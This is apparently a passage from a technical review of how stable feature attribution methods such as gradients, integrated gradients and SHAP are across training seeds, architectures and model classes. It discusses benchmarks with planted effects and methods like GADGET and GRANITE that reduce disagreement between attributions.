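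The training settings are another possible explanation. Both kinds of network used the same weight decay, but the image networks had a learning rate 100 times higher, which makes the decay act 100 times faster. Some differences in the initial weights don't affect the loss, as when features are duplicated. At a constant learning rate, weight decay removes less than 2% of such a difference in the tabular networks by the end of training, but over 80% in the image networks. The initial weights could therefore have influenced the tabular results more because training did less to erase them.

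### Comparing the gradient with its alternatives

These experiments provide little evidence that other methods are steadier than the plain gradient when the seed changes. Apicella and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. They plot the overlaps for each method instead of listing them. They report that the sources of randomness that cause more disagreement for the gradient also do so for the other three methods, but they do not claim that any method had a higher overlap than the gradient. Watson and colleagues did not test plain gradients.

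*Causal Integrated Gradients* also has no result for the plain gradient, but it compares several alternatives in networks trained on gene data. With one of its two gene graphs, a typical gene's percentile rank had a standard deviation across seeds of 9 to 11 points for ordinary integrated gradients and 12 to 16 points for DeepSHAP, a SHAP approximation based on DeepLIFT. The causal version was about as stable as ordinary integrated gradients. Unrelated rankings would give a standard deviation of about 28 points. A standard deviation of 10 points is far lower, but it is still 100 places in a ranking of 1,000 genes.

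*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared plain gradients with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes by choosing which of 50 customers to visit next. Afifi trained six types of network with four seeds each and used each method to find which locations and constraints influenced each choice. With plain gradients, two seeds agreed on the most important location 50% to 52% of the time. With integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, they also agreed about half the time, so neither method was more consistent than plain gradients on this measure.

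### Grouping features

Agreement was often much higher when Afifi added up the gradients by type of constraint, such as capacity, geometry or time windows. For networks with a plain attention encoder, the most important type was the same for two seeds 95% to 99% of the time. For the graph-based networks, agreement was 81% to 89% if the software blocked every choice that broke a constraint, but only 63% if the networks had to learn most constraints from penalties. Agreement for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was between 63% and 85%, so on this measure they did no better than the gradient.

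Grouping raises agreement partly because two networks can agree by chance much more often on a few types of constraint than on dozens of locations. Agreement will also be high, whatever the seed, if one type dominates almost every decision. In the attention networks, for instance, capacity and demand accounted for about 60% of the total gradient on average. A comparison between unrelated decisions in the same network, like the one Black and colleagues made, would show how much of the agreement is specific to the decision.

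Afifi attributes the low agreement on single locations to near-ties, because many locations have similar attributions and the network's preferred choice leads the next best by only about 2 logits. The similar attributions are a plausible reason, since a small change can reorder those locations. The 2-logit lead is a weaker reason, because it makes the preferred choice about seven times as likely as the next best.

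Grouping can also remove real instability. For example, the split between the wired switches depends on the seed, but their slopes sum to 2 in every network that fits the data. This works only if the user adds the slopes with their signs. Afifi adds absolute values, and that total can differ between networks that fit the data equally well. It is 2 for slopes of 1.2 and 0.8, but 3 for slopes of 2.5 and −0.5.

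Image attributions can be grouped in a similar way. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) combines attributions within image regions and then calculates correlations between the regions' scores. Most of these correlations stayed highly stable across seeds in two standard image networks, although attribution maps can vary with the seed. Any grouping loses detail, so a dispatcher may learn that time windows drove a decision but not which customer's time window it was.

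### What instability shows

Watson and colleagues blame the models, rather than the attribution methods, for the inconsistency. They point out that consistency was only weakly correlated with two measures of explanation quality, at 0.4 and −0.3. These weak correlations don't establish that the attributions were accurate. The SVM control is better evidence for their claim, and so is their finding that networks trained from different seeds had similar final layers but very different middle layers.

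When plain gradients vary between retrained networks, the variation reflects real differences between the networks. Showing this doesn't require an experiment, because calculating the gradient involves no sampling and different gradients always mean different functions.

Methods that rely on sampling add their own noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources by changing the model's seed while keeping the SHAP estimator's seed fixed, and then doing the reverse. The model's seed generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, including German Credit, while the estimator's seed caused more on two larger ones.

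Attribution methods can also introduce biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined whether attributions favour certain words or positions in a text, using ten models fine-tuned with different seeds. It argues that if the model were the only source of such a bias, every method would show it for the same model. Not every method does, so at least some methods must contribute to it. This inference is reasonable when the task gives no reason to expect the preference, but in general two methods can differ without either being biased, because they may measure different things.

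Even an accurate gradient can exaggerate how much two models differ, because a tiny, high-frequency wave can change the gradient greatly while barely changing the output. Occlusion can distinguish this from a difference that matters, which gradients alone can't do, because it measures the change in output directly. In the experiments of Apicella and colleagues, occlusion followed the same general pattern as the gradient, which suggests that different initial weights also change how networks respond to larger changes. However, an occluded input may be as unrealistic as one with only one of the wired switches on. Apicella and colleagues also caution that different attributions don't prove that the networks use different causal mechanisms.

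Whether the instability is a problem depends on what the user wants to know. An auditor examining one deployed model needs that model's attributions, even if a retrained copy would have different ones. For a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease, the instability is a problem because a ranking that changes with the seed partly reflects the initial weights instead of the biology. A bank that regularly retrains its credit model may give a rejected applicant a correct account of the current model, but by the time the applicant has acted on it, a new model may respond differently to the changes the applicant made.

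## Experiments that change the architecture or model class

When researchers retrain the same network, they compare functions that one architecture can represent. A different architecture or type of model may be unable to represent those functions, so its attributions can still differ from the original network's no matter how much data or how many seeds researchers use.

Suppose a decision tree and a linear regression both learn f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ from data in which the features are independent fair bits. With enough data, the tree can reproduce f exactly, while the regression converges to the closest linear function, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − ½. At (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are (½, ¾, ¾) for the tree and (½, ½, ½) for the regression, the same as for f and g earlier. At (1, 1, 0), x₂ gets ¼ in the tree but still ½ in the regression. More data won't remove these differences, and neither will averaging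 over seeds, since an average of linear models is still linear.

The two models can still classify all eight possible inputs the same way. If an output above 2.2 counts as positive, both label only (1, 1, 1) as positive.

### Equal labels, different SHAP values

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, measured this kind of disagreement on 24 tabular datasets, using SHAP values rather than gradients. The author trained four models built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, then compared how each pair of models ranked the features for the same test case. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5 and 18.0% had one below 0.3. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

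The formal definition of prediction agreement requires two models to give the same label to every input in the dataset. The experiment used a weaker condition, keeping only the test cases that all five models labelled the same way, which were 68.3% of the total on average. Even on these cases, one model might give the label a probability of 51% and another 99%.

Five models form ten pairs, so the 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 cases. The largest dataset alone would supply about 9,000 test cases for each of the three seeds, so the study must have used only some of the eligible cases. The paper doesn't explain how the author chose them.

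The author also used a different SHAP method for each group, Tree SHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, and these can fill in absent features differently. In a check on five datasets with LIME, which treats every model the same way, the average correlation was 0.66 between tree-based models and 0.58 between those and the logistic regression, a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.26 for SHAP. The author attributes the smaller gap to LIME's local linear approximations, but some of the SHAP gap may also come from the switch between SHAP methods.

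To rule out random variation in training, the author compared XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds. Their SHAP rankings matched perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. The author calls this the paper's central result, but the control is weak. The study used XGBoost's default settings, which sample neither rows nor features, so changing the seed should produce the same model. A fairer comparison is between different tree-based models. XGBoost's average correlation was 0.73 with LightGBM, 0.61 with the random forest and 0.43 with logistic regression. The model class still seems to matter, but less than the control suggests.

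Another experiment included small neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed only slightly more than a neural network and a tree-based model did, so model class explains little of the disagreement for neural networks. The paper acknowledges that this result complicates its account and suggests that the networks differ because their training starts from different weights.

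Disagreement often involved the features a user would look at first. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, although only 8.0% of pairs had no top feature in common. On the Adult census data, XGBoost mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression favoured education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might be alarmed by the logistic regression but not by XGBoost. But the relationship column has categories such as "husband" and "wife", so the two models may be getting partly the same information from different columns, as with the wired switches.

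The author suggests checking individual cases by averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of available models. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. These thresholds were tested on the datasets they came from, so they may work less well elsewhere.

### The theorem's missing step

The paper also claims to prove that more data will not close the gap between model classes. According to its theorem, if the true function contains an interaction, two tree-based models with equal labels will have the same SHAP rankings in the limit of infinite data, while a tree-based model and a linear one will not.

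The first step in the proof for tree-based models is an argument that, as the data grow, two such models will almost never give different labels. The second step is to infer that the averages behind their SHAP values, and therefore the SHAP values, must converge. This inference would hold if SHAP explained the labels themselves, as zeros and ones, but it doesn't hold for scores or probabilities. In the opening example, the models gave identical labels on every input but had different SHAP values. A decision tree with eight leaves can compute either function, so two trees can do the same.

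The step also proves too much, because it doesn't depend on the models being trees and would apply equally to a tree and a linear model with the same labels. Their SHAP values would then converge too, and the gap the theorem is meant to establish would disappear.

One could repair the argument by assuming that the scores of all tree-based models converge to the same function and that SHAP fills in absent features the same way for each. The argument would then not need equal labels. The theorem's claim that the gap is zero whenever the true function has no interactions is also false. A tree-based model can fit a curve such as x², which a linear model cannot, so their attributions can differ even when the features don't interact.

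The opening example still supports a simpler point, that models which can't represent the same functions may never agree on attributions. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how large the gap is.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, applied 13 attribution methods to eight pretrained image classifiers, all of which classified the same 1,000 photographs. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Most of the others were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and pass information between them through attention. In ViT-B/16, every patch can attend to every other, while Swin-B restricts attention to local windows.

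The table shows two of the measures for three networks. Instability is the change in the map when the image changes slightly, so lower is better. The faithfulness estimate measures how well the attributions of groups of pixels match the change in output when those groups are hidden, so higher is better. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

| Method | Instability: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Faithfulness: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
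|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Gradient times input | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The plain gradient was 3.5 times less stable in ViT-B/16 than in ResNet-50, while the stability of integrated gradients differed much less between the two. Integrated gradients were more stable than the plain gradient in ViT-B/16 and Swin-B but less stable in the other six networks. SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient in all eight, as expected from averaging over noise, but this didn't make it more faithful. In MaxViT-S, another transformer, its faithfulness estimate was −0.33, compared with 0.31 for the plain gradient.

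Averaged over the eight networks, the plain gradient had a faithfulness estimate of 0.14, the highest of the 11 methods that worked on every network, while integrated gradients scored 0.05. This is weak evidence for the plain gradient, because the differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it, which removes the signs that integrated gradients use to separate pixels that raise the output from those that lower it. A second measure, faithfulness correlation, was close to zero for every method and did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.57).

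The best methods for finding the object also depended on the network. When methods were ranked by how often their highest value fell inside a box around the object, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between networks. This test is easy, since a random point falls inside the box about 60% of the time. With exact outlines, none of the methods that Nishankar and colleagues scored put more than 60% of its attribution on the object, compared with 18% for a random map.

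The reported results come from a single seed, and the benchmark includes only one trained copy of each network. The score of 2.69 for ViT-B/16 might therefore be specific to that copy rather than typical of the architecture. Testing on 1,000 images makes each network's scores more precise, but it doesn't show how much they would change if the network were retrained. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture and size vary together, as Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge.

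### Patterns that come from the architecture

Some patterns in attribution maps come from the architecture rather than the object. Grad-CAM's maps had square blocks in three of the transformers. These models' last layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so the software enlarges the map 32 times to cover the image. Nishankar and colleagues could rule out Swin-B's attention windows as the cause because the blocks also appeared in networks without such windows. Plain gradients have a separate value for each pixel and don't show these blocks. In Swin-B, the gradients showed a finer texture that seemed to line up with the windows, but Nishankar and colleagues didn't measure it.

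Comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ isolated another problem. Grad-CAM++ is a variant that weights each position by a ratio of higher derivatives, and the denominator of this ratio can come close to zero. On 100 images, the median instability in ViT-B/16 was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, while in Swin-B the median was 0.18 for both. The code for the two methods differed only in the weights, so the weights must cause the difference in ViT-B/16. Attention across the whole image may push the denominator towards zero, but this is less certain because the two networks also differ in other ways.

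The same check showed that the software can greatly affect instability scores. Grad-CAM's average instability in ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main benchmark but 0.27 in the rerun, which used different code and settings. This gap is about as large as the gaps between many of the architectures.

Some patterns in plain gradients follow from the design of the layers. Suppose a convolution uses a filter three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time. The filter then covers every second pixel twice and the rest once. If all the weights are 1 and all the outputs count equally, the gradient along a row is 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, whatever the image shows. Patches can have a similar effect. ViT-B/16 applies the same weights to each 16 × 16 patch, so the gradient in every patch is a mixture of the same fixed patterns and can change abruptly at the borders between patches. These patterns correctly describe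 the network's sensitivity, but a viewer could mistake them for features of the photograph.

Normalisation affects contributions more directly. Many transformers rescale each layer's activations to a standard spread. Doubling all the activations entering this step leaves its result essentially unchanged, so gradient times input, calculated at that point, sums to about zero however large the output is. Along a straight line from a zero baseline, the result changes only very close to zero, so integrated gradients calculated at the same point would depend almost entirely on how the network responds to near-zero activations.

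Nishankar and colleagues did not vary convolution stride, patch size or normalisation in isolation, so their benchmark can't show how much each contributes to the differences between networks.

### Larger networks

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks have clearer attribution maps, as they might if they learn more meaningful features. They trained or fine-tuned 11 networks of 7 million to 303 million parameters, each with three seeds, on pictures of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. They then measured how well the maps from five attribution methods matched outlines of the animal or the disease.

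Ninety statistical tests compared networks of different sizes within families of similar networks. The largest network scored best in 11 tests, smaller ones matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 found no significant difference. Most of the differences were small. However, half the tests used a measure that stayed close to its chance value of 0.5 for several methods, so it had little power to detect an effect of size.

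Scores were generally low. ResNet-18 and the much larger ResNet-101 both classified the pet pictures almost perfectly, but the plain gradient's highest-ranked pixels fell inside the animal's outline 34% and 35% of the time, respectively. Random pixels would have done nearly as well, since the animals covered about 30% of the image on average.

Attributions that match poorly may still be correct, because a network can use the background to make its prediction. Two networks can also have similar scores but different maps. For example, one could rely on a cat's ears and the other on its tail, and both could score 35%. The study doesn't support the idea that larger networks have better-placed maps, and its scores can't show whether large networks agree with one another more than small ones do.

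### Graph networks

In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) compared the features that different architectures use. They studied graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. For each class, they calculated integrated gradients for ten varied examples, averaged the absolute values, and listed the top 20 features. They did this for four architectures on 13 datasets.

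The share of the top 20 features that at least three of the four architectures had in common ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. It was highest for two small sets of university web pages and lowest for Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages. On Cora, a set of papers described by the words they contain, it was 0.29, which is far above chance because Cora has 1,433 features. Sahoo and Mishra suggest that architectures agree less when they rely mainly on the links instead of the features.

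These figures come from one seed, so some of the disagreement may be due to the seed rather than the architecture. Across five seeds, Sahoo and Mishra divided the number of features two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. On Cora, this ratio was 0.90 for one architecture but between 0.21 and 0.33 for the other three. A ratio of 0.21 means that two lists of 20 shared only about seven features. We can't subtract this variation from the differences between architectures, because the seed measure compares two lists, while the architecture measure requires three of four to agree.

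High agreement across seeds can also be uninformative. One architecture had identical top features on Squirrel with all five seeds. But when the network kept only those features, it scored 0.20, about the same as another architecture with 20 random features.

### Gradients compared with the alternatives

Among gradient-based methods, integrated gradients had the clearest advantage over gradient times input on graph networks. Sahoo and Mishra kept only the top 20 features from each method and measured how accurate the network remained. Integrated gradients did better in nine of 12 combinations of dataset and architecture and tied in the other three. For one network on Cora, it scored 0.72, while gradient times input scored 0.41. A zero baseline suits this task because zero means a word is absent. The comparison used one seed and didn't include the plain gradient.

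On images, the results depended on the data. In Cedro and Chlebus's tests, the plain gradient matched the outlines on COVID-19 X-rays better than integrated gradients did for all 11 networks. On the pet pictures, integrated gradients did better for eight networks, but by at most about one percentage point. These results and the mixed stability results from Nishankar and colleagues give no general reason to prefer integrated gradients to the plain gradient for images. There is a better case for SmoothGrad if the aim is stability under small changes to the image.

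These results can't be combined into one ranking because they measure different things. The SHAP correlation of 0.42 comes from comparing two models on the same case, while the instability of 2.69 comes from comparing one network's maps of two nearly identical images. The outline score of 35% comes from comparing a map with a person's idea of what matters. None of the four studies measured how well the plain gradients of two architectures agree on the same input, so they don't show whether integrated gradients or SHAP would increase that agreement. To find out, researchers would need to train several copies of each architecture from different seeds, apply every method to the same inputs, and compare agreement between architectures with agreement between seeds.

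## Disagreement between methods, and tests with a known answer

Two methods can also give conflicting results for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

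### How much the methods disagreed

From these answers, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures. Feature agreement is top-k overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods put it in the same position, sign agreement counts it only if both give it the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. The last two measures are Spearman's rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. These two apply to any set of features the user chooses.

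These measures have very different chance levels. With seven features and k = 5, two random rankings average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement.

Krishna and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and LIME. One dataset was COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a commercial score of their risk of reoffending. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. This held for both the logistic regression and the neural network, as one would expect if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

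Signs can differ for the same reason. If a higher income lowers the predicted risk of default, the gradient for income is negative for every applicant. But the contribution of income, measured from the average income, is positive for anyone who earns less than average. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial that gave a past bankruptcy opposite signs, and considered the prediction trustworthy only under the one with the positive sign. Both explanations could have been correct if one number was a sensitivity and the other a contribution.

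For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, but that overstates it, because a word that both methods select but place one position apart counts as a mismatch. Feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient times input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random rankings of a sentence of average length.

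On photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, while LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across larger image segments. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may explain the gap. LIME and Kernel SHAP may also agree more because both hide segments and fit a linear model to the resulting outputs.

### How people chose between attributions

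In a separate online study, 25 participants from universities and companies each saw five pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, each pair came from the example where the two methods' rankings matched best, so the methods may disagree more in typical cases.

When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick either method or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. In about a third of the reasons they gave, participants cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another third, they said that one result matched intuition better, and in another 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

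Using intuition to choose between methods is risky if the purpose is to find flaws in a model, because an attribution that correctly reveals reliance on an irrelevant feature will look wrong to someone who assumes the model is sensible. One participant gave a better answer, saying that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare the prediction with a baseline case or describe the model's local behaviour.

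Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method; five had no way to decide; and two would measure faithfulness. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which total 12 people. The interviewees came from explainability groups and mailing lists, so the two studies can't establish how common the problem is among people who use machine learning.

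### Two ways to create a known answer

Users cannot check which attribution is right on a real model, because nobody knows the correct decomposition. Deleting features shows how the output changes, but it doesn't determine how to divide an interaction between them. Researchers therefore also test attribution methods on synthetic functions that they know in advance.

In the most common design, researchers generate data from a known function, train a model on it, and compare the attributions with the function. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) calls a model trained on such data a grey box, because researchers have good reason to believe it uses certain cues but don't fully understand how it works.

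The weakness of this design is that the model may not have learned the function. Suppose the data come from f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the switches x₂ and x₃ always match, and the network learns h = x₁ + 2x₂ instead, which predicts these data perfectly. From a zero baseline, the contributions in h at (1, 1, 1) are (1, 2, 0), but the test scores methods against the Shapley values of f, which are (1, 1, 1). It would therefore fail a method that describes the network correctly and pass one that wrongly splits the credit between the switches. The NObSP benchmark has the same weakness.

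The alternative is to set the model's weights by hand so that it computes the known function. Jumelet and Zuidema call such a model a glass box and cite earlier work by Hao, who built recurrent networks for formal languages this way. Any mismatch between the attributions and the known function then comes from the attribution method. But a hand-built network may lack the irregularities that training produces, such as gradients that change abruptly between nearby inputs, so it could make the plain gradient look more reliable than it is on trained networks.

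In both designs, researchers must still decide what counts as the correct attribution. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, note that some earlier benchmarks treated true gradients as the correct attributions and others used Shapley values. Each choice favours the methods that measure the same quantity.

### Planted effects without interactions

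Koenen and Wright avoided disputes about interactions by planting only additive effects. Their first example was

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

X₁ and X₂ follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2. X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. For a model that has learned this function exactly, the attributions at the input (1, 2, 1, 1) would be as follows.

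| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from the average | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The plain gradient ranks x₃ highest, integrated gradients from zero rank x₂ highest, and integrated gradients from the average rank x₁ highest. None of these differences comes from an error, an interaction or sampling noise. Expected gradients give x₃ zero because the square of x₃ averages exactly 1 over the data.

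Koenen and Wright group the methods by the reference point they use. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad use none, while gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation have a built-in one, usually zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose one. The Shapley-based methods, which are expected gradients and DeepSHAP, use many.

In the main experiments, they planted 12 effects at a time, trained a network on the data, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. They did this 200 times for each setting. Adding a constant to the attributions doesn't change the correlation. For X₂, the attribution is x₂ with a baseline of 0 and x₂ − 2 with a baseline of 2, and both correlate perfectly with the true effect. The test therefore measures how well a method tracks changes in a feature's contribution from case to case, whatever the baseline.

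Plain gradients and SmoothGrad failed this test for every type of effect. This was to be expected for linear effects, because the slope is the same in every case while the contribution varies. For features with only the values 0 and 1, the correlation was often strongly negative. Koenen and Wright suspect this is because the networks behave oddly around these two values. For instance, if a network's slope is steeper at 0 than at 1, the gradient is largest when the feature contributes nothing, and the data contain no values in between that would prevent this.

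Gradient times input came close to the true effects when those effects were linear but did much worse when they were not. A step function is the clearest case, because its slope is zero on both sides of the step, whatever the step's height. The Shapley-based methods and integrated gradients with the average as baseline correlated highly with the true effects throughout.

Preprocessing strongly affected methods with a zero baseline. They worked well when Koenen and Wright rescaled each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes zero the average value. They did worse when the features kept their original values or were only divided by their largest absolute value, especially if the effects were complicated. Numbering a feature's categories 1, 2, 3 caused similar problems, but giving each category its own column did not. Using the average as the baseline largely fixed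 these problems.

If a network had learned an additive function everywhere, changing the baseline for integrated gradients would shift all of a feature's attributions by the same amount and leave the correlation unchanged. The drop in correlation therefore suggests that the networks differed from the planted function somewhere between zero and the data, where they had few or no training examples.

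The plain gradient did much better when the task was to find which features mattered at all. Only 10 of the 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright counted how many of those 10 were among the ten largest attributions in each case. The plain gradient was almost perfect for linear effects and categories, even with little training data. Integrated gradients did worse, because a relevant feature near its baseline value gets an attribution near zero. A version of DeepSHAP was the most reliable overall and beat the gradient for nonlinear effects with plenty of training data.

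Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Real data from COMPAS gives this some support. Methods other than plain gradients produced highly correlated attributions for each feature across defendants, even though they often ranked the features differently for the same defendant. The simulations are weaker support because they contained no interactions or correlated features, so they could not reveal disagreement from those sources.

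### Formal languages with known dependencies

To test whether methods can find interactions, Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to recognise two artificial languages. In the first, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, and the remaining symbols are chosen at random. In the second, a string is valid if its round and square brackets nest correctly, as in ([]). They made invalid strings by changing a single symbol, and trained each network until it classified every training and test string correctly. A network can't do this reliably from single symbols alone, so it must have learned the dependencies between them.

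The methods then measured the interaction between each pair of symbols. For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the others. A method scores 1 if the symbol's true partner always ranks first, 0 if it always ranks last, and about 0.5 if the rankings are random. Group ablation, the simplest method in the table, replaces both symbols and records the change in output.

| Method | Identical symbols: zero baseline | Valid strings as baselines | Invalid strings as baselines | Brackets: zero baseline | Other bracket type as baseline |
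|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The baseline mattered at least as much as the method. A zero baseline replaces a symbol with a vector of zeros, which never occurs in training, so even a perfect classifier can respond to it in any way. The best baseline for brackets replaced each bracket with one of the other type facing the same way. Replacing one bracket makes a valid string invalid, but replacing its partner too makes the string valid again, so partners interact strongly. The altered strings also resemble those the network saw in training.

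Archipelago scores a pair of symbols by inserting it into the baseline string, which explains its results on the first language. Inserting two identical symbols makes an invalid baseline valid but leaves a valid one valid. Jumelet and Zuidema write that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently failed to find the correct interactions, but each method had a perfect score on this language with one of the baselines.

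The bracket swap only works for brackets. Conditional removal is more general and did almost as well, at 0.99 for both Shapley-based indices. It draws replacements from valid strings that match the symbols kept, which was practical because the languages are small enough to list every valid string up to a certain length. For ordinary text, researchers would need another language model to supply the replacements.

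Jumelet and Zuidema then tested a version of the language model RoBERTa that had been trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically, such as an adjective with its noun. Scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.76. The zero baseline, which did badly on brackets, was among the best here, with scores of 0.70 to 0.75 for group ablation and the two Shapley-based indices.

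Success on the artificial languages therefore didn't predict which baseline would work on English. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because nobody knows whether RoBERTa relies on grammatical dependencies. A low score could mean that the method missed them or that the model doesn't use them much. The degree to which the interactions matched the grammar had a correlation of only 0.14 with the model's judgement of the sentence, which suggests that these dependencies explain only part of its behaviour.

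### Regions in which methods agree

Another response to disagreement is to divide the inputs into regions where the methods give similar results. If the features of f are independent fair bits, then at (1, 1, 1) the pure effects are (½, ½, ½), the Shapley values are (½, ¾, ¾), and the full effects are (½, 1, 1). If we divide the inputs by the value of x₃, the function is x₁ where x₃ = 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ where x₃ = 1, so neither region contains an interaction. When the reference distribution for (1, 1, 1) includes only inputs from its own region, all three methods give (½, 1, 0).

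Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduced GADGET, a method for finding such regions. For each row of data, it traces how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Without interactions, these curves differ only in height, so GADGET centres them and measures how much their shapes still differ. It tries many ways of splitting the data in two on one feature, keeps the split that leaves the least variation within the two parts, and repeats this in each part. The paper proves that the variation eventually reaches zero if the user allows splits on every feature involved in the interactions.

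One test used a function in which the slope of x₁ is 3 when x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. A small neural network learned the function well (R² of 0.94). Averaged over all the data, the curve for x₁ was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect. GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, almost exactly where the slope changes sign, and nearly all the variation in x₁'s effect within each part disappeared.

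*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as a generalisation of GADGET and similar methods. The method splits the data into regions to directly reduce the disagreement between two attribution methods. The paper proves that if two methods fill in absent features the same way, any difference between them comes from interactions. If they treat interactions the same way but one uses marginal removal and the other conditional removal, the difference comes from dependence between features. Splitting on a feature can reduce either kind of difference, because a feature that is constant within a region cannot interact or vary with the others.

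Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals, with ten features describing the time and weather. The table shows the disagreement that remained for a model built from decision trees, as a percentage of the disagreement without any splits. Three levels of splits allow up to eight regions.

| Disagreement between | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on predictions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
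| Full and pure effects on the model's error | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Conditional and marginal effects on predictions | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal effects on the model's error | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A neural network and a random forest had similar results, with 2% to 16% remaining after three levels. Some regions are easy to interpret. For example, GRANITE separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. Herbinger and colleagues chose the regions separately for each kind of disagreement, so the low percentages in different rows don't all apply to the same regions.

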